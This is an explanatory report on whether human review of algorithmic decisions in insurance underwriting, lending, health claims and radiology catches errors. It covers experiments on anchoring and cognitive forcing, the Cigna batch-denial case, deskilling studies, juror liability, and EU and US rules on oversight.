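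Life underwriters who choose among a few classes with the help of a manual probably disagree less than that. Still, some of the 27% of holdouts whose class changed would probably have changed class if a second underwriter had reviewed them too. An insurer could find out how many by sending some holdouts to two underwriters separately. If the two agreed on 85% of files, software that agreed with one of them on 73% would look considerably better than it does when the underwriter is assumed to be always right.

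### Experiments in lending and credit rating

The nearest experiments come from neighbouring parts of finance. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports a randomised experiment in car lending. Algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. The two performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but human underwriting did much worse on riskier and more complex ones, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly stable.

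Under the usual approach to referral, software keeps the easy cases and people get the hard ones. If insurance underwriters also did worse on complicated files, referral would send them the cases where they needed the most help. But a life underwriter can obtain a doctor's statement before deciding, so referral may improve the evidence even if it doesn't improve the judgement. Lenders also learn about defaults much sooner than life insurers learn about deaths, so lending algorithms are easier to train and test.

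The researchers suggest that conflicts of interest, as well as the difficulty of complex loans, may explain the algorithm's advantage. That advantage was larger around approval thresholds where the underwriter's interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. An insurer whose underwriters are under pressure to approve business might have a similar problem. The experiment compared algorithmic with human underwriting, so it doesn't show whether human review would have improved the algorithm's decisions.

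In *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?*, Lee, Woo and colleagues asked 257 business students in South Korea to each rate the creditworthiness of 30 companies on a 20-point scale. The students entered a rating, saw the AI's rating and then chose whether to change their own. All the experiments used this human-first order, so they can't show whether another order would have worked better.

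The students changed their rating in only about a third of cases, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Each extra point of difference between their rating and the AI's raised the chance of a change by about 7 percentage points. But when the gap was wide, those who did change moved a smaller fraction of the way towards the AI's rating. Students who moved further towards it were more accurate. Their first answers therefore anchored them and reduced the benefit of the advice, as in the veterinary experiment, where radiologists rarely revised a finished answer.

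In the second experiment, the students also saw each company's rating from the previous year before making their own. They accepted the AI's advice in 30% of cases, compared with 36% in the first experiment. However, the two experiments involved different students, and they were not professional credit analysts. The closest parallel in insurance is the renewal of a commercial policy, where the underwriter can see last year's premium even if the software's proposal stays hidden until the underwriter has answered.

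### Underwriting with AI in 2026

Insurers describing their use of AI stress that a person decides, but they are vague about what that person sees first. In Davis's *AI speeds up underwriting, but the decision stays human*, Mike Maletsky, a vice president at the specialist insurer Hiscox, says the company uses AI to collect information and handle administrative work, while an underwriter says yes or no. If that is all the AI does, the underwriter's first judgement remains independent of it. But Maletsky also wants underwriters to be willing to disagree with a model's output, which suggests that some tools offer conclusions too. He doesn't specify whether underwriters see those conclusions before forming their own.

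A May 2026 survey found that people who use these tools are wary of them. It covered 270 underwriting executives and 273 underwriters in the United States and Europe, according to the trade publication Carrier Management. Among the executives, 92% said better decisions were a benefit of AI, compared with 76% of the underwriters, and no underwriter treated AI as a fully trusted part of the job. Sixfold, which sells AI for underwriting, commissioned the survey, and every respondent's organisation was already using or testing AI. The survey collected opinions and didn't measure how often underwriters accept wrong answers from AI.

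The consultancy McKinsey has proposed a "machine-first, human-governed" model for insurers. In this model the machine starts and humans are in charge, but an insurer would still need to measure how many of the machine's errors its underwriters catch.

*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a machine-first system that assesses applications for business insurance. One AI agent reads the documents, checks them against the insurer's guidelines and drafts a recommendation. A second agent, running on the same language model, looks for errors and unsupported claims, and the first then revises its draft once. The underwriter receives the recommendation with the main evidence, the reasoning and links to the source documents, and can question the system in a chat window. The system's output has no field for a binding action,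 so it can't issue a binding quote until the underwriter accepts, changes or overrides the recommendation.

Roy and Singh tested the system on 500 prepared cases. The first agent alone was right in 92% of them, and adding the critic raised this to 96%. The system wrongly recommended accepting 18 risky applications without the critic and 5 with it. The critic helped most with complex cases, where accuracy rose from 85% to 93%. In one case, a restaurant stated in its application that it served no alcohol, but its menu listed cocktails. The first agent missed the contradiction and the critic found it.

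Human underwriters score 100% in the preprint only because experienced underwriters supplied the reference answers, so the score can't show that a person working alone would beat the system. The preprint also doesn't report how often reviewers corrected the system's remaining mistakes. The critic caught 87% of the problems in the first agent's drafts, but that figure doesn't show how well a person would check the final version.

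With the software wrong in 4% of cases, the review reduces errors only if the underwriter's catch rate is more than 24 times the false override rate. An underwriter who caught half of the mistakes would have to wrongly change fewer than about 2% of the correct recommendations. Roy and Singh estimate that the underwriter would spend 5 to 10 minutes on each case, compared with about two hours to do the whole job by hand. That may be long enough to follow the links and confirm the facts behind a recommendation, but finding a fact that the system overlooked is harder. In one case, both agents failed to recognise that a daycare on the premises triggered a special underwriting rule, and an underwriter who read only the evidence they had selected could easily have missed it too.

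## What makes a human check more than a formality

An underwriter who reads only the evidence a program has selected can't notice a fact the program left out. A useful check requires access to the original evidence, such as the whole medical record for a coder, or the images as well as the program's marks for a radiologist. The reviewer also needs time to examine it, authority to overrule the program, and enough skill to know when to do so. Reviewers also shouldn't lose out by disagreeing, as the checkers of death certificates did when cash awards depended on their output.

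A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that a check is a formality. Suppose software gets 10 of 1,000 billing codes wrong. A coder who catches six of the errors and never changes a correct code will agree with the software 99.4% of the time, compared with 100% for a coder who approves everything unread. To tell them apart, the hospital has to look at what each coder reads and how long they take, or test them on errors it already knows about.

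### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the American insurer Cigna used software to reject some health insurance claims. These claims were for treatment that patients had already received, so the case did not involve underwriting.

The software, known as PxDx (procedure to diagnosis), checked each test or procedure on a bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, a doctor employed by Cigna had to sign the denial. According to internal documents and former employees, these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. They denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that 50 claims took 10 seconds.

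Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a simple process for speeding up payments. It said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically paid 94% of those claims, and had medical directors review claims whose codes didn't match. It also said the software used no algorithm or AI and the doctors had no incentive to deny claims. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* adds that no more than 50 claims went to a doctor at a time, for individual review. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no alternative.

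The two accounts differ more on how long the doctors spent than on what they reviewed. In the same filing, Cigna said that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The software had already compared most of this information. A doctor could notice that the software had matched the codes wrongly, but not that the patient's record contained a good reason for the test.

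One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When the patient appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then reviewed the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Access to the records evidently doesn't guarantee a good review. One successful appeal doesn't show how often the denials were wrong, and even a count of all successful appeals would be little help in estimating that, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

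Cigna also gave its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many of these claims they had handled. A doctor who stopped to question a denial would have handled fewer claims, so the scorecard could discourage disagreement even if doctors had no incentive to deny claims.

In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of a lawsuit by Cigna members go ahead. The members said their policies promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. The court held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with that wording. The ruling was based on the members' allegations, which had not been proven. The court dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the policy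 terms that covered the services. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, so the court has yet to decide how carefully the doctors reviewed claims.

Giving reviewers more time would not be enough if software also chose what they read. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn of a "toothless human-in-the-loop". They worry that AI-generated summaries may give medical reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer, and that insurers may press reviewers to follow the AI's recommendations. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without seeing an AI-curated summary or a recommendation to deny, though they accept that this would save less time.

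### Making people think before they accept advice

A reviewer who has the evidence, time and authority may still accept the machine's answer without much thought. Researchers have tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which means designing the software so that people have to think before they can use its advice. For example, reviewers may have to give their own answer before they see the machine's.

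The food-choice study mentioned earlier, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), tested three alternatives to showing an AI's suggestion immediately, using members of the public. The 199 online workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

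When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants in the three forcing groups followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw the suggestion at once. The forcing groups picked the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for those who saw it at once. People without AI picked it in 49%, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong suggestions.

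Forcing did not make people more accurate overall. The forcing groups picked the right ingredient for 57% of the meals and the others for 56%. Both would have done better by accepting every suggestion, since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals. The averages imply that forcing reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. Forcing made participants better at rejecting bad advice, but they probably also rejected more good advice, like the veterinary radiologists who answered first.

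The three versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than those without forcing, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64.

Later results have been less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants had to write their own response before seeing the AI's. This did not reduce the harm from false statements in the AI's text, and participants found it too much effort. They relied on the AI more when they didn't have to write first, possibly to make up for the extra work of writing first at other times. The researchers recommend asking for an answer first only when the AI does not show high confidence. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric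 patients, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The measures were least useful for people who don't enjoy demanding thought, who may need them most.

Of the three versions that Buçinca and colleagues tested, only answering first was also tested in the experiments with professionals described earlier, and the results were inconsistent.

### Showing uncertainty, hiding answers and planting errors

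Software can also show how confident it is. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's explanation, plus its confidence whenever it was unsure, did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. Before relying on confidence scores, a hospital should check that they separate its software's right answers from its wrong ones, as the helpful scores did in *Beyond Accuracy*.

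The effort of checking also matters. *AI Watchdog* cites a series of five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. When an AI suggests a sepsis code, a link to the words "sepsis ruled out" in the record makes the code easier to check than to work out unaided, but no link can help the coder notice a code the AI missed.

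An organization can also hide the machine's answer on a random sample of cases. Unlike an insurer's random holdouts, this requires no new evidence. A hospital could hide the suggested codes on 5% of stays and have senior coders independently check those stays and an equal number where the suggestions were visible. It would learn how accurate its coders are without the software and whether the suggestions lead them to repeat its errors, but would lose any time the suggestions would have saved on the 5%. In radiology, hiding the answer altogether could deprive a patient of the software's benefit. The department can avoid this by revealing the answer once the radiologist has recorded a reading, which is the periodic human-first review that Cabitza and colleagues recommend.

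Planting known errors in the software's output directly measures a reviewer's catch rate. Airport screening software does something similar by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The sample has to be fairly large, because a coder who catches 10 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 30% to 70%. Catching 50 of 100 narrows the range to about 40% to 60%. The planted errors should resemble the software's real ones.

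Several of the radiology experiments used planted errors to study how professionals respond to them, not to keep professionals alert at work. The evidence that planted errors would improve attention is weak, as early errors had no clear effect on later judgements in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Reviewers who know about planted errors might also come to distrust correct answers, so a hospital should track the false override rate too.

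### Does working with AI build skill or erode it?

All these measures depend on the reviewer being able to find the error. Someone who always starts from the machine's answer might never learn to find errors, or might lose the ability. But reviewers can also learn from a machine that is usually right.

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on lung cancer diagnosis at a Chinese teaching hospital, with hypotheses and analysis plans registered in advance. The participants were medical students with no experience of reading scans. In the first experiment, 336 students attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on 10 cases, then judged whether the nodules on 30 chest CT scans were cancerous. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see the AI's output in the workshop, while judging the scans,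 in both phases or in neither. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans.

The table also shows the results of simulated votes, in which a third student settled the matter if the first two disagreed.

| AI in the workshop | AI while judging scans | Accuracy | Share of cancers found, compared with no AI | Accuracy of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | | 70% |
| No | Yes | 75% | 9 points lower | 83% |
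| Yes | No | 71% | 5 points lower | 73% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 5 points higher | 89% |

Students who had trained with the AI and then worked alone were 3 points more accurate than those who never saw it, but they found fewer cancers. Both differences are close to what chance could produce. Taking a vote among the AI-trained students improved accuracy little, because they tended to misjudge the same scans. If their errors had been independent, a vote would have been right 80% of the time. A department that trains everyone with the same software may therefore get less from a second opinion than it expects.

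The students who had the AI in both phases were nearly as accurate as the AI alone, which was right 83% of the time. They rejected 65% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones, so they were about four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. To be more accurate than the AI, they needed to be five times as likely.

The second experiment, with 80 students in each group, tested what happens after students lose access to the AI. One group saw its output on the first 15 scans and judged the last 15 alone. On those last scans they were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for students who had never seen the AI, and they also found more of the cancers. A third group, who saw a reduced version of the AI's output only in the workshop, reached 82%.

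So practice with AI can improve later unaided work, at least in beginners. These students had little skill to lose, and reading 15 scans with a mostly correct AI served as extra training. The experiments were also too short to show what happens over months or years, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

Experienced doctors, however, may become worse at finding growths without AI after they have worked with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or in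 the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

The two findings are compatible because beginners can learn from seeing good answers, while experts who no longer have to search may search less well when the software's answers are unavailable. If so, trainees and senior radiologists might need different arrangements. A department could test both groups by hiding the software's answer on some scans.

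### How jurors judge the order of reading

Radiologists also have to consider how a court would see a missed finding. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a patient's brain bleed on a CT scan, although AI had correctly flagged it. In the scenario, described in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

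Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports on a study that varied only how a radiologist had used the AI. Nearly 75% of jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% if they had read it both before and after seeing the flag. The article describes the first group of jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the percentages imply about 40%.

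The jurors were more forgiving of the radiologist who had missed the bleed twice. Perhaps they took the first reading as a sign of care. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said reading twice would take longer but reduce liability when a radiologist misses something. A department could have a legal reason to make radiologists read scans before seeing the AI's result, even if doing so finds no more disease. The result comes from one fictional case in which the AI was right, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a wrong flag.

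An earlier experiment by Bernstein and his colleagues suggests that jurors also respond to information about the AI's errors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the radiologist's defence was weaker when the AI had found something the radiologist missed. When both had missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but that fell to a third when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

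Fear of a lawsuit can discourage radiologists from disagreeing with the software, as two radiologists in the aneurysm study indicated. A hospital that records the software's flags may want to store the software's known error rates alongside them, so that a court can see how often a flag is a false alarm.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

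These articles explicitly cover skill and authority, but they set no minimum time per case or catch rate and don't specify whether the person must answer first. Being aware of automation bias may not prevent it, and awareness did not protect the education researchers described earlier.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Software that proposed a risk class for the man with high blood pressure would count as high-risk if he applied in the EU. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, gives insurers more time to comply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including insurance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

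EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A decision can fall under this rule even if a human signs it. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

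The case concerned a loan, but the same argument could be made against an insurer that buys a mortality score from another company and nearly always follows it. The court's test depends on how heavily people rely on the score, not on how often it is wrong. An insurer whose underwriters closely follow an accurate score may therefore be subject to the restrictions on automated decisions even if they make few errors.

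In December 2023, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI that state regulators can issue to insurers. Under the bulletin, each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI systems, with controls that match the risk to consumers. One factor in judging that risk is how far humans are involved in the final decision.

The bulletin sets no standard for how thorough this involvement must be, so a regulator would have to ask what the reviewers see and how many errors they catch. Many insurers could not say how many errors their reviewers catch, because they would need to know which of the model's answers were wrong. Mello and colleagues report that a significant share of insurers don't document how accurate their models are.
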